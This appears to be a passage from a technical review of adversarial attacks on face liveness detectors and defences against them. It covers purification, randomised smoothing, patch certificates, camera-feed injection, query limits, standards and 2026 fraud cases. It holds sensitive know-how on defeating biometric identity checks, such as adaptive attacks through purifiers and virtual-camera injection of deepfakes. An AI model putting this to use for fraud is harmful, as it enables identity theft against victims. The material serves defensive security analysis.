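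The paper gives no accuracy for unaltered recordings after filtering, so the effect on genuine speakers is unknown. Accuracy also combines false acceptances and false rejections. The paper's explanation for the improvement assumes an attacker who doesn't know about the filter, and the test used perturbations computed without it. The results support smoothing against such perturbations, but they are weak evidence about an attacker who accounts for the filter. They also may not carry over to faces, because synthetic speech may leave coarser traces than a good screen replay does.

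Geometric changes had a similar effect on adversarial fingerprint images. In *Adversarial attacks on fingerprint liveness detection*, Fei, Xia and colleagues (2020) attacked three CNNs that distinguish live fingers from fakes. After a random rotation of up to 30 degrees, the networks classified about half the adversarial images correctly again. When the images were both resized and rotated, the networks classified most of them correctly.

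The team then built noise and small rotations into the attack, which made it only slightly more resistant. But these rotations were much smaller than those in the test, so this is weak evidence that rotation is hard to overcome. Face attacks have been more resistant. Patnaik shows AdvGen images that still passed as live after being rotated or folded, or after changes in camera position or brightness.

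### What diffusion purification does to a spoof

Blurring treats all fine detail alike. A diffusion model has learned what images usually look like, so in principle it can remove a perturbation and keep or rebuild real detail. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) calls DiffPure, introduced in 2022, the canonical defence of this kind for images. *Fragile by Design* (2025) describes its two stages. The first mixes the image x′ with random noise z:

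x_noisy = √a · x′ + √(1 − a) · z.

The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the image remains. In the second stage, the diffusion model removes the noise in many small steps and produces a new image, which goes to the classifier.

If a is 0.99 and pixel values run from −1 to 1, the noise typically changes each value by about 13 levels out of 255. At any one pixel, this hides both a perturbation of 8 levels and moiré stripes of 4 levels. A regular pattern across thousands of pixels may still be detectable, and whether the model restores it depends on what the model has learned.

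Purification may make a replayed face look live, a problem that normally doesn't arise in object recognition, where a purified picture of a cat still shows a cat. A purification model trained mostly on ordinary portraits would be unlikely to restore screen stripes, and could turn a spoof that the classifier would have rejected into one it accepts. Training the model on spoofs as well might preserve the stripes, but it might also add faint ones to live faces.

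Some liveness research relies on separating a spoof image into a live face and "spoof noise". Bousnina describes an earlier network that does this and then classifies the noise. *Modeling Spoof Noise by De-spoofing Diffusion and its Application in Face Anti-spoofing* (2024) applies a diffusion model to the same problem. A purifier instead passes the cleaned face to the classifier.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that, on general images, purifiers rarely restore the original response and mostly smooth or redirect the perturbation's effect. Diffusion purifiers also made stronger structured changes to unaltered images than blurring or JPEG did. Such changes may not matter for recognising a cat, but they could easily alter the texture that a spoof classifier measures.

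### Attacks that include the cleaning step

An attacker who knows about T can try to raise f(T(x + δ)) instead of f(x + δ). This is easy for a blur, which has an exact gradient. JPEG's rounding has no useful gradient, so attackers use an approximation called BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation). The attack runs the real filter to get the score but computes the gradient as if the filter had left the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports that this works relatively well against blurring and JPEG, because their output stays close to their input. It is much less effective against diffusion, which changes the image more.

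When T is random, the attacker adjusts by averaging over many random versions of it, as Zhang and colleagues averaged over simulated camera captures in 2019. A random defence also gives the attacker a chance to succeed by retrying. If a perturbed spoof passes with 30% of random crops, sending the same file three times gives a 1 − 0.7³ = 65.7% chance that at least one attempt passes. With a fixed filter, a file that fails once fails every time. The operator can make the result less random by averaging the scores of, say, 20 crops, but this means running the classifier 20 times. Adding noise and taking a vote over many copies, known as randomised smoothing, can give a proven limit on the size of perturbation the defence withstands.

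A purifier combines randomness with a very long calculation, so early tests often relied on weak attacks. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how two teams re-tested diffusion purification. One team used PGD with exact gradients through the whole purifier, averaged over its randomness. It found that earlier work had overestimated robustness, and estimated robust accuracy at about 46.84%. The other team estimated 45.83%.

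*Keep It Real* (2025) shows how misleading a failed attack can be. It first tried to imitate a diffusion purifier with a simpler network and use that network's gradients. After about 2,000 hours of GPU time, accuracy on 100 images at a budget of 8/255 was 69%, higher than without the attack. A second attack, using 100 rounds of PGD, started from 64 correctly classified images and gave an estimated worst-case accuracy of 14.1% (9 of the 64). With so few images, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 25%, still far below 69%.

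Exact gradients have since become easier to compute. Normally, the attacker has to store the result of every purification step to work backwards through them, and can run out of memory. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) introduces a method whose memory use does not grow with the number of steps. It warns that approximate gradients may make a defence look stronger than it is, and that a randomised defence needs repeated testing because the same image can be classified differently each time.

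Tests of some newer purifiers still rely partly on approximations. *NADD* (2026) evaluates its defence with attacks averaged over 20 random runs, but uses an approximate gradient where the full gradient cannot be computed, so its robustness figures for those cases may be too high.

Face attackers have also begun to plan for purification. *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (2025) designs perturbations that stop face matchers from recognising people in photos and are meant to survive a diffusion purifier. The approach would need separate testing against a spoof classifier, but there is no obvious reason it would fail.

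### Running time

A 3 × 3 blur on a 224 × 224 colour image takes about 1.4 million multiplications. ResNet-18 needs roughly 1.8 billion for the same image, so the blur adds less than a thousandth to the computation. JPEG compression and a single random crop also take little computation. A learned denoiser adds at least one pass through another network, which could double the time if that network is as large as the classifier.

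Diffusion is much slower. *NADD* reports that removing the noise can take up to several hundred steps, each of which runs the diffusion network. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) lists slowness as a main limitation of existing purifiers. The small classifier built by Jabbar and colleagues takes about 19 milliseconds per image on an embedded computer. If each denoising step took the same time, 100 steps would add 1.9 seconds and 300 would add 5.7. Real diffusion networks are usually far larger than that classifier, so a phone would probably need longer and a busy login service would need many more GPUs.

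Large images can multiply the computation again. *Fragile by Design* describes splitting images bigger than the diffusion model's input into overlapping patches of 256 × 256 pixels. A 512 × 512 face image needs nine patches if they overlap by half. An operator could shrink the face to fit one patch, but Khan's results suggest that this alone would make ordinary spoofs harder to detect.

Slow purification also means that testing the defence takes a lot of compute. With 100 denoising steps and an average over 20 random runs, each PGD step takes 2,000 forward passes through the diffusion network, plus the gradient computation. A 100-step attack takes 200,000 forward passes per image.

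## Certified limits on what a perturbation can do

Every robustness figure so far was measured against a particular attack, and a better attack can lower it. A certificate proves that, for a given image, no change below a stated size can alter the classifier's decision, even if the change comes from an attack that nobody has invented yet.

In the three-pixel example from the first section, the spoof has z = −0.2, and changing each pixel by up to ε raises z by at most 12ε. The classifier is therefore certain to reject the spoof for any ε below 0.2/12, or about 0.0167, which is four levels out of 255. The attack in that example succeeded because its budget of 0.03 was above this limit. A safe distance is much harder to prove for a deep network because the gradient changes from one image to the next.

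Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, stress that a certificate shows that a decision is stable, not that it is correct. If the classifier confidently accepts a good printed photo as a live face, the certificate proves only that it would accept slightly altered versions too. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier both labels correctly and certifies against perturbations of a given size. Accuracy under any attack of that size can't be lower than this.

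Even certified accuracy can mislead in liveness detection. A classifier that rejects everyone would have a certified accuracy of 79.27% on the WMCA test set at every perturbation size, because spoofs make up 79.27% of the set and no perturbation can change the classifier's decision. A certified result for spoofs therefore means little without the BPCER, the proportion of genuine presentations that are rejected.

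### Randomised smoothing

Checking a large network exactly takes far too much computation. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided the problem by certifying a vote over noisy copies of the image, which works with any classifier. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) sets out the procedure:

1. Make a small set of copies of the image, add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and classify each copy.
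2. Take the most common answer as the candidate.
3. Classify a second, much larger set of noisy copies and count how many give the candidate answer.
4. Use the count to calculate p, a lower confidence bound on the true share of noisy copies that give this answer.
5. If p is above one half, return the answer with a certified radius of σ × Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. The radius limits the L2 size of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

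The proof works because changing the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote can't change much. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, a perturbation of L2 size 0.25 leaves at least 90.8% of the copies with the same label. The certificate ends at an L2 size of 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58, where the guaranteed share falls to one half.

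A budget of 8/255 allows far larger perturbations. A colour image of 128 × 128 pixels has 49,152 values, and changing each of them by 8/255 gives an L2 size of

√49,152 × 8/255 ≈ 6.96,

which is twelve times the certified radius. A radius of 0.58 covers a change of 8 levels in only 343 of those values. Making the whole image one level brighter has an L2 size of 0.87, so even that falls outside the certificate.

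Cohen and colleagues also proved that no method that uses only the vote shares can certify a larger radius than theirs. Certifying a larger radius requires more noise, a more lopsided vote or information about the network itself.

### What the noise does to spoof cues

Noise with σ = 0.25 typically changes each pixel value by about 64 levels out of 255, while the moiré stripes in the earlier examples were 4 levels high. A detector may still find the stripes, because it can combine evidence from many pixels.

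Stripes of 4 levels that cover the whole 128 × 128 image have an L2 size of about 3.5, or 14 times σ. An ideal detector, given the exact pattern in advance, would find them in practically every noisy copy. If the pattern covers only 400 of the 49,152 values, its L2 size is 0.31 and the detector would misclassify about 27% of the copies. The vote would still reject the spoof, but with a certified radius of only 0.16. A real network isn't given the spacing or angle of the stripes in advance, so it would do worse.

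Erasable cues limit every kind of certificate, just as they limit adversarial training. A perturbation of L2 norm 3.5 removes all the stripes and turns the spoof into the matching live face, so no method can certify the spoof beyond that distance unless the classifier also rejects the live face.

Cohen and colleagues argue that higher-resolution images can tolerate more noise (a higher σ) before the content that identifies their class disappears. This is reasonable for a picture of a dog, whose outline survives when a network averages neighbouring pixels to suppress the noise. But averaging also removes the fine texture that spoof classifiers rely on. Like blurring, the noise could also make a live face look like a print, so the classifier would have to train on noisy images of both classes.

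The cost in accuracy was already large for everyday objects. These are Cohen and colleagues' results from 2019 on ImageNet, a dataset of photos in 1,000 classes:

| Certified L2 radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes how later teams enlarged the certified radii, partly by adding adversarial training. It also cites several results that suggest an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness in smoothed models.

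### Forward passes per login

The confidence bound limits the radius even when every noisy copy gives the same answer. The table assumes σ = 0.25, a unanimous vote and a 0.1% chance that the bound is wrong. The times are for Jabbar and colleagues' small classifier, which processes 52 images per second on an embedded computer.

| Noisy copies | p | Certified radius | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 | 2 seconds |
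| 1,000 | 0.993 | 0.62 | 19 seconds |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 0.80 | 3 minutes |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 | 32 minutes |

Reaching p = 0.99 takes at least 688 copies, or about 13 seconds. A server with a large GPU would be much faster, but it would still do hundreds of times the work for each login.

An operator could do most of this work in advance by certifying a test set of spoofs and running only the vote at login. Eleven unanimous copies are enough to return an answer with at most a 0.1% chance of error, and the system can reject the image if the vote is too close. Certifying the test set shows what share of those spoofs are protected, but it proves nothing about the image submitted at login. To prove something about that image, the system would have to certify its "live" answer. A certified radius of 0.58 would mean that no spoof the vote would reject lies within 0.58 of the image.

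### Certificates from a single pass

Brau and colleagues describe a faster method, which limits how sharply the network's score can change. A score has Lipschitz constant L if changing the image by an L2 distance d never changes the score by more than L × d. If a spoof's score is on the spoof side of the threshold by a margin m, its certified radius is m/L. Calculating this radius takes one forward pass and no random sampling.

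An ordinary CNN has a Lipschitz constant L, but the simplest way to estimate it, multiplying the constants of the layers, usually gives a value that is far too high. Twenty layers with a constant of 2 each give an estimate of about a million, so a margin of 1 certifies a radius of about one millionth. Designers therefore hold every layer to a constant of 1 and train the network to produce large margins. Standard attention layers have no Lipschitz constant, so detectors built on transformers would need a different design.

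The speed would suit a phone, but the distance between a spoof and the nearest live image limits these certificates too. If a network's Lipschitz constant is 1, its outputs for two images can differ by no more than the distance between the images, which could make faint cues hard to use.

### Protecting only the "spoof" decision

A liveness attacker gains nothing by turning a live face into a spoof, so a certificate for live faces is mostly wasted. An asymmetric certificate covers only one class. (*An Overview and Prospective Outlook* uses "asymmetric" for something else, noise that is stronger in some directions than in others.)

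Smoothing can become asymmetric through its threshold. Suppose the system accepts an image only if a share t of its noisy copies look live, and a particular spoof has a share q. The bound by Cohen and colleagues implies that the spoof stays rejected within a radius of σ × (Φ⁻¹(t) − Φ⁻¹(q)). With σ = 0.25, and leaving out sampling error:

| Share of live votes required | Radius for a spoof with 1% live votes | Radius for a live face with 99% live votes |
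|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| 99% | 1.16 | 0 |

The stricter threshold shifts all the protection to spoof classifications. It also rejects any live face with less than 99% of the votes, so BPCER would rise. Even then, 1.16 is still a sixth of 6.96.

Another approach uses a spoof score s that is a convex function of the pixels, meaning that its graph never falls below any of its tangents. An image counts as a spoof when s is positive. The tangent then gives a lower limit on the score of every altered version:

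s(x + δ) ≥ s(x) − ε × (sum of the absolute gradients at x).

If the spoof score s is convex, a rejected image x stays rejected as long as every pixel value changes by less than s(x) divided by the sum of the absolute gradients of s at x. For example, if s(x) is 2 and the absolute gradients add up to 100, the certified budget is 0.02, or about 5 of 255 levels per pixel value. Computing this budget takes one forward and one backward pass, and the result is in the same units as a PGD budget. The method can't guarantee that a live face stays accepted, because a convex score can rise faster than its tangent.

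Convexity is awkward for faces because a system that accepts two images must also accept every blend of them. The overlaid faces that Fitzsimmons and Czajka created with a sheet of glass resemble such blends. Computing a convex score from chosen features instead of raw pixels would loosen this restriction, but the certificate would then also have to account for how fast those features can change as the pixels change.

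### Masking a sticker or a pair of glasses

A limit on the total change is a poor fit for printed glasses or a sticker, which can change a few hundred pixels completely. Patch certificates instead allow any change within a region of limited size. Xu and colleagues list physical adversarial patches as a less studied threat to liveness systems.

PatchCleanser, one of the certified defences covered in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024), hides parts of the image with a set of masks. At least one mask must fully cover the patch wherever it is. According to *PatchCURE* (2023), if the patch is p pixels wide and neighbouring masks are s pixels apart, each mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide. For a 48-pixel patch on a 224 × 224 image, a spacing of 30 gives 36 mask positions, with each mask 77 pixels wide and hiding about 12% of the image.

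*CrossCert* (2024) describes how the method reaches a decision. If all 36 masked copies get the same label, the method returns that label. Otherwise, it takes each copy whose label differs from the majority and adds every mask in turn on top of the first. If all the twice-masked versions of a copy get the same label as that copy, the method returns that label. If no copy passes this check, it returns the majority label.

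An image is certified if the classifier labels it correctly under every pair of masks. Suppose an attacker adds a patch to a certified spoof image. In the first round, one mask covers the whole patch, so that masked copy is labelled "spoof" and keeps the label under any second mask. If another copy is wrongly labelled "live", one of the second masks covers the patch and changes the label, so the "live" label is rejected. The final answer is therefore "spoof" wherever the patch is and whatever it contains.

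The second round recovers the correct label, which a liveness check doesn't always need. *MRCert* (2026) distinguishes this recovery from certified detection, which only raises a warning when a masked copy disagrees. A login system could treat every warning as a rejection and accept a face only if all 36 copies look live. This would certify any spoof that the classifier rejects under each single mask, and would take 36 forward passes. But a live customer would be rejected if even one copy failed. If each masked copy of a live face failed independently 1% of the time, about 30% of genuine attempts would fail. The failures would probably overlap, so the real figure should be lower, but it needs measuring.

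Current certified accuracies are high for ordinary objects and small patches. *CertMask* (2025) needs only one round of masking. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a patch covering 2% of the image, it reached a certified accuracy of 98.9% with a ResNet and 99.0% with a vision transformer, compared with 94.4% and 96.4% for PatchCleanser.

The results are much worse when the detail that distinguishes the classes is small. Saxena, Verma and Sharma (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, found that PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of traffic signs with normally trained classifiers, because one mask can hide the symbol in the middle of a sign. Training a ResNet-50 on images with pairs of masks raised its certified accuracy from 4.8% to 60.0%.

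Spoofs could show both patterns. A print or a screen leaves traces across the whole face, so a mask that covers a sticker still leaves plenty of evidence, provided the classifier has learned to use it. Pixel-wise training such as DeepPixBiS might help, because it assigns a label to each region. If the remaining cues are faint, however, a masked spoof may look live, and the certificate is lost. When the artefact is a pair of printed glasses on a real face, the mask that hides the glasses leaves only real skin. The classifier can't reject the masked image without also rejecting a genuine customer with the same area masked, so more training would not produce a useful certificate.

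To defend against adversarial glasses, a mask must cover the whole frame, which hides most of the eye region. The proof also starts from the already cropped face. If a sticker makes the face detector shift the crop, pixels far outside the patch change, and the certificate no longer applies.

### Certified face matching, and an attack outside the limit

No team appears to have published a certified spoof classifier as of late 2026. The closest experiments are on face matchers. *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022) used randomised smoothing to certify matchers against changes to facial attributes. It describes the certified accuracy as "remarkably low" within the range of changes that preserve a person's identity.

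Paik, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition*, produced the first certificate for matchers that compare people who weren't in the training data. Such a matcher has no fixed classes and accepts a match if the angle between two feature vectors is small enough. They proved that a Lipschitz constant of 1 is sufficient for these matchers too, and that the certified radius grows with the length of the feature vector.

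This is because, with a Lipschitz constant of 1, a perturbation of L2 size 0.5 moves the end of the vector by at most 0.5. That can turn a vector of length 1 by up to 30 degrees, but a vector of length 5 by less than 6 degrees. Ordinary training methods gave very small radii, so Paik and colleagues developed a training method to enlarge them.

Kim and colleagues tested this matcher in 2025 with the generated faces that had fooled Amazon's service. At the threshold they used, the matcher accepted 0.1% of ordinary impostors and 83.97% of genuine pairs. Between 75.65% and 91.18% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the gender or race the team chose for the generated face. When the attack didn't use scores from the matcher, 11.60% to 39.34% succeeded.

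This is consistent with the proof, which covers only images close to a given photo, because the generated faces don't start from a photo. A conventional query attack on the same matcher succeeded 25.53% of the time, with perturbations of average L2 size 6.71. Kim and colleagues call perturbations of this size well beyond the usual limits. But if pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the image is 112 × 112, a common size for matchers, 6.71 spread evenly changes each value by only about 9 levels out of 255. *Position* (2025) argues more generally that certified robustness does not yet imply model security.

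Four adversarially trained matchers without certificates rejected every generated face at the threshold used in the main test. But they accepted only 12.84% to 51.90% of genuine pairs at that threshold, so a service could hardly have used them. At a looser threshold, one of them accepted up to 82.55% of faces generated without using its scores, and 16.63% of ordinary impostors.

A certified spoof classifier would have a similar weakness. Its certificate for a rejected print would cover that image and slight variations of it, but not a sharper print, a different screen or an injected deepfake.

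## Protecting the camera feed and limiting queries in a remote identity check

Suppose a bank lets people open accounts from home. A customer photographs an identity document and takes a selfie, and the bank's server runs the spoof classifier and the face matcher on the selfie. Because the customer controls the phone, a dishonest customer can replace the selfie before it reaches the bank.

ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), an early draft of an international standard, describes two ways to inject fake images into a camera feed. The attacker can give the app a fake camera that behaves like a real one, or replace the real camera's image before it reaches the rest of the system. According to the draft, this is harder on a phone than on a computer, but still possible.

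### Sending an unaltered photo of the victim

As Zhang and colleagues objected in 2019, an attacker who can inject images may not need a perturbation, because the victim's unaltered photo should already pass as live. A perturbation could also stop the photo from matching the victim's face.

Xu and colleagues illustrated the problem by sending genuine images to three classifiers twice and counting the second submission as an attack. The classifiers keep no record of earlier images, so each image got the same score both times. The middle column below is therefore 100% minus the BPCER. (The paper gives 98.91% for MDFAS, but its other figures imply 98.61%.) The last column is the same calculation for the team's results on SiW, a dataset that neither CDCN nor SAFAS was trained on.

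| Classifier | Reused OULU-NPU images accepted | Live SiW images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| CDCN | 93.6% | 53.8% |
| SAFAS | 93.1% | 74.6% |
| MDFAS | 98.6% | 99.0% |

The SiW figures are probably a better guide to photos from an unfamiliar camera. CDCN rejects nearly half of such photos, so a perturbation could help the attacker. But even without one, an attacker with three different photos would get at least one past CDCN about 90% of the time, if the results are independent. Adversarial training wouldn't prevent this, since a classifier that rejected these photos would also have to reject the customer's own selfies.

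### When a perturbation becomes useful again

The objection assumes that the bank accepts any genuine-looking photo. If the bank instead asks for a new video in which the customer turns their head, an old photo is not enough and the attacker needs a deepfake. The deepfake may contain traces that a detector can find, and a perturbation could hide them.

Many deepfakes would pass a spoof classifier without an adversarial perturbation. Xu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on prints, screen replays and deepfakes. It accepted only 1.9% of deepfakes from FaceForensics++, one of its training datasets, but 99.8% of those from DeeperForensics, which it had not been trained on. Of the six models they tested on DeeperForensics, the one that accepted the fewest deepfakes still accepted 13.3% of them, and it rejected 79.5% of the live faces. Trying another deepfake generator is probably easier than computing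 a perturbation, so perturbations matter most once a detector works well on the deepfakes that attackers can make.

Some invented figures show what a hardened classifier could add. An attacker injects 1,000 deepfake videos, and 30% of those that escape injection detection also pass the head-turning challenge. The classifier accepts 20% of the videos that pass both checks if they are unperturbed and 90% if they are perturbed. Hardening reduces the acceptance rate for perturbed videos to 40%.

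| Injected videos that escape detection | Reach the classifier | Accepted, unperturbed | Accepted, perturbed | Accepted, perturbed, hardened classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 6 | 27 | 12 |
| 2% | 6 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 100% | 300 | 60 | 270 | 120 |

Better injection detection (second row) stops more perturbed videos than hardening does (first row). But an attacker who finds a way around injection detection can reuse that method (last row), and hardening then stops 150 videos.

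Perturbations still matter if the bank blocks injection completely, because the attacker can show a perturbed image to the camera instead. In the 2019 experiment, perturbations designed to survive recapture succeeded up to 82.5% of the time.

### Measures around the classifier

| Measure | Mainly hinders | Doesn't stop | Cost to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested camera | Injected images of any kind | Prints and screens shown to the camera | Excludes devices without the hardware |
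| Injection detection | Fake cameras and tampered apps | Tampering that leaves no visible sign | Blocks some honest people with modified phones |
| Movement challenge | Old photos and recordings | Deepfakes made in real time | Takes several seconds and is hard for some disabled people |
| Active light | Recordings, prints and screens | A convincing simulation of the reflections | May take longer or fail in bright sunlight |
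| Pass-or-fail answers | Query attacks that need scores | Transfer attacks | Gives less help after a failed attempt |
| Attempt limits | Query attacks and repeated guesses | Attacks prepared on a copy of the model | Locks out some genuine customers |
| Query monitoring | Long runs of similar images | A single prepared image | Requires the bank to keep data from failed selfies |

An attested camera proves where an image came from. The server sends a random number, and the camera uses a secret key in its hardware to sign that number together with the image. The server checks the signature. Changing one pixel would invalidate the signature, and an old image would carry the wrong number.

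Xu and colleagues call hardware signing the optimal solution to digital replay, but it requires phone makers, operating-system companies and liveness providers to cooperate, and they had not done so by 2024. *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*, a July 2026 article on the trade news site Biometric Update, reported that experts considered camera-firmware signing possible but unlikely to become mandatory soon. Many webcams and built-in cameras remain unprotected.

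Without attestation, the app has to look for signs of tampering. The ISO/IEC draft suggests checking for virtual cameras, phone emulators and changes to the operating system. An unexpected image resolution can also indicate tampering, and the app can use the phone's motion sensor to check whether the phone is moving. An attacker who controls the phone can try to disable these checks or fake their results.

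### Challenges and active light

A challenge works only if the attacker can't predict it. If the app randomly asks for "left, then right" or "right, then left", a recording of one order has a 50% chance of matching, and an 87.5% chance of matching at least once in three independent attempts. With 100 equally likely sequences, these figures fall to 1% and about 3%. The ISO/IEC draft suggests using more than 100 sequences and choosing one on the server, so that the attacker can't alter it on the phone.

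Random sequences make perturbations harder to prepare because the attacker hasn't seen the frames in advance, but Xu and colleagues did not measure how much harder. The sequences don't stop a deepfake that copies the attacker's movements in real time.

Active light adds a check that requires no action from the customer. The phone's screen flashes a random series of colours, and the server checks that the reflections on the face match the series. Six flashes in four colours give 4⁶ = 4,096 possible series, so a recording made for one series would rarely match the next. The reflections can also reveal shape, because a nose and cheeks reflect light differently from a flat sheet of paper.

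Xu and colleagues recommend active sensing for medium- and high-value transactions, and single-image checks only where the transaction is small and the bank can trust the camera. They describe infrared light as a way to avoid visible flashes, but many devices lack the necessary sensor. They also warn that ordinary screen flashes may be open to manipulation, because nothing verifies the integrity of the colour signal. They did not measure APCER or BPCER for a system with active light, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

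The server also needs to use its own clock to check that a response is fresh. Xu and colleagues cite timestamp errors of several seconds on some Android versions, and an attacker who controls the phone can alter the time.

### Limiting what an attacker learns

Most query attacks use the liveness score to find which changes help. If the bank returns only "rejected", the attacker can't tell that a change has raised the score from 0.10 to 0.12. Some attacks need only the final decision, but they usually take many more queries. The bank should also avoid revealing which network rejected the selfie, because that would let the attacker work on one test at a time.

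Hiding the score is much less useful if the classifier runs inside the app, because an attacker may be able to extract the classifier and test images without contacting the bank. Running it on the server avoids this, although perturbations developed against another model may still fool it.

Attempt limits make long query attacks difficult, but short ones can also work. In the Amazon test, CDCN's APCER more than tripled after one query. Limits also matter for ordinary spoofs. MDFAS accepted 1% to 4% of them, depending on the dataset, so Xu and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need 25 to 100 tries.

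A limit of three attempts per account still allows 1,200 queries across 400 accounts, so the bank also needs limits that cover devices and groups of related accounts. Within one account, three attempts can raise an attacker's chance of success from 20% to as much as 49%.

Query monitoring can detect an attack by comparing each new selfie with recent failures and flagging near-copies. If every image in a query attack stays within 8/255 of the same original, no two of them differ by more than 16 levels at any pixel. Two genuine selfies usually differ by more than that in places, because the hand and head move. Comparing new selfies with accepted ones would also catch plain reuse, but the bank would have to store and protect more biometric data.

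### What the standards require

ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers the testing and reporting of presentation attack detection. CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, notes that the ISO/IEC 30107 series deals only with attacks presented to the camera. That scope would include a printed adversarial image but not one injected into the camera feed, so a 30107-3 result gives a bank no evidence about injection.

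CEN/TS 18099, a European technical specification from November 2024, fills part of that gap. It covers testing with injection attacks and with genuine users, but not presentation attacks or the evaluation of cryptographic hardware. Its international successor, ISO/IEC 25456, was still a working draft in mid-2026, according to ISO/IEC's project page. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) gives 2027 as the planned publication year.

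The April 2025 draft of the successor has three levels. The first can be a self-assessment. The second requires at least ten kinds of injected material, two injection methods and 25 person-days. The third requires 15 kinds, three methods and at least 30 person-days. For a pass, the laboratory must also run at least 300 genuine transactions, with a recommended maximum rejection rate of 15%, which is high for a bank. iProov (2026), which sells liveness checks, reports that its product rejected 1.3% of genuine users in its CEN/TS 18099 evaluation.

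A product fails if an attack succeeds, the laboratory can repeat it, and the attack's difficulty is no higher than the level being tested. The draft measures difficulty in points. The table below shows how a perturbed deepfake might score if the attacker had obtained the classifier's weights. The category in each row is an assumption.

| Factor | Preparing the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
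| Time: under 25 days, then under one day | 6 | 3 |
| Skill: expert, then proficient | 5 | 2 |
| Information: critical, then public | 6 | 0 |
| Access to the product: moderate | 2 | 2 |
| Equipment, victim's photo and supervision: easiest category | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 19 | 7 |

The total of 26 falls in the "enhanced basic" range of 20 to 29. The second level requires a product to resist attacks rated up to 39, so this attack would make it fail.

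But the laboratory may never test images optimised against the classifier. The draft doesn't include them in its examples of injected material, which are replays, edited images, animated faces, morphs, deepfakes and synthetic faces. A laboratory could still include them, because the draft allows it to customise material for a particular system. A bank that wants evidence about perturbations has to ask for that test specifically.

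The draft also doesn't require the laboratory to report an attack success rate. If an attack works 5% of the time, there is a 36% chance that 20 independent tries would all fail.

Biometric Update reports that the European identity-proofing specification ETSI TS 119 461 makes injection tests and documented evidence mandatory. Singal (2026), in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*, reports that qualified trust service providers need tests of presentation attacks, injection attacks and face matching by the end of 2026. These are companies that the EU approves for services such as legally recognised electronic signatures. ISO/IEC has a separate project, *Biometric deepfake attack detection*, on testing deepfake detectors.

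The US standards agency NIST publishes guidelines for digital identity. FaceTec, another liveness company, quoted a draft that required presentation attack detection with an impostor acceptance rate below 15%, and objected that the draft did not require compliance with a standard such as ISO/IEC 30107-3. According to iProov (2025), the final guidelines also include controls for injection attacks and require providers to check media for signs of AI generation when they verify identities at the second assurance level or above. Neither company's account mentions testing with images optimised against the classifier.

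### Tests and fraud in 2026

Independent injection tests became more common in 2026. The laboratory iBeta began offering them in June, up to Level 3. By September, eight providers had passed independent assessments (Burt, 2026, *Advance.AI targets regional growth as SE Asia’s local IAD provider*). In October, Burt reported that a product from Idemia PS had blocked every attack in a test by the laboratory BixeLab (Burt, 2026, *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation*). These results are encouraging for the attacks the laboratories used, but they are evidence of adversarial robustness only if those attacks included perturbations.

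The US Department of Homeland Security runs its own tests, called the Remote Identity Validation Rally. Biometric Update's *Remote Identity Validation Rally enters biometric PAD phase* describes the first three phases, which covered matching selfies to documents, checking documents and detecting presentation attacks. Kimery's *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the department expanded the programme to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents.

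Attackers already have injection tools. In August, Okunytė (2026) reported on software that passes off fake photos and videos as a live camera feed, in *Researchers uncover Android toolkit built to fool live identity checks*.

*能点头、会眨眼，却不是真人！AI生成的“假人脸”真能通过人脸识别认证吗？* (马, 于 and 王, 2026), a China National Radio report, describes such an attack from a court case in Hangzhou, China. Two men obtained victims' phone numbers, profile photos and identity details, then used AI face-swapping to make videos of the victims nodding and blinking. A virtual camera app on a phone replaced the real camera feed with these videos. The men got into shopping accounts, sold the delivery addresses and shopping-cart details, and also passed real-name checks for paying customers.

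Zhang Xiaohan, a researcher at Fudan University, told reporters that AI videos can now reproduce the required movements and coloured reflections well, which weakens the case for relying on screen flashes alone. Zhang also pointed out that cheap or modified phones can't guarantee that the camera feed hasn't been tampered with, and that servers may be unable to run complex checks on every request. Zhang advised users to turn on two-factor authentication, so that an attacker whose fake face passes would still need something else, such as a code sent to the phone.

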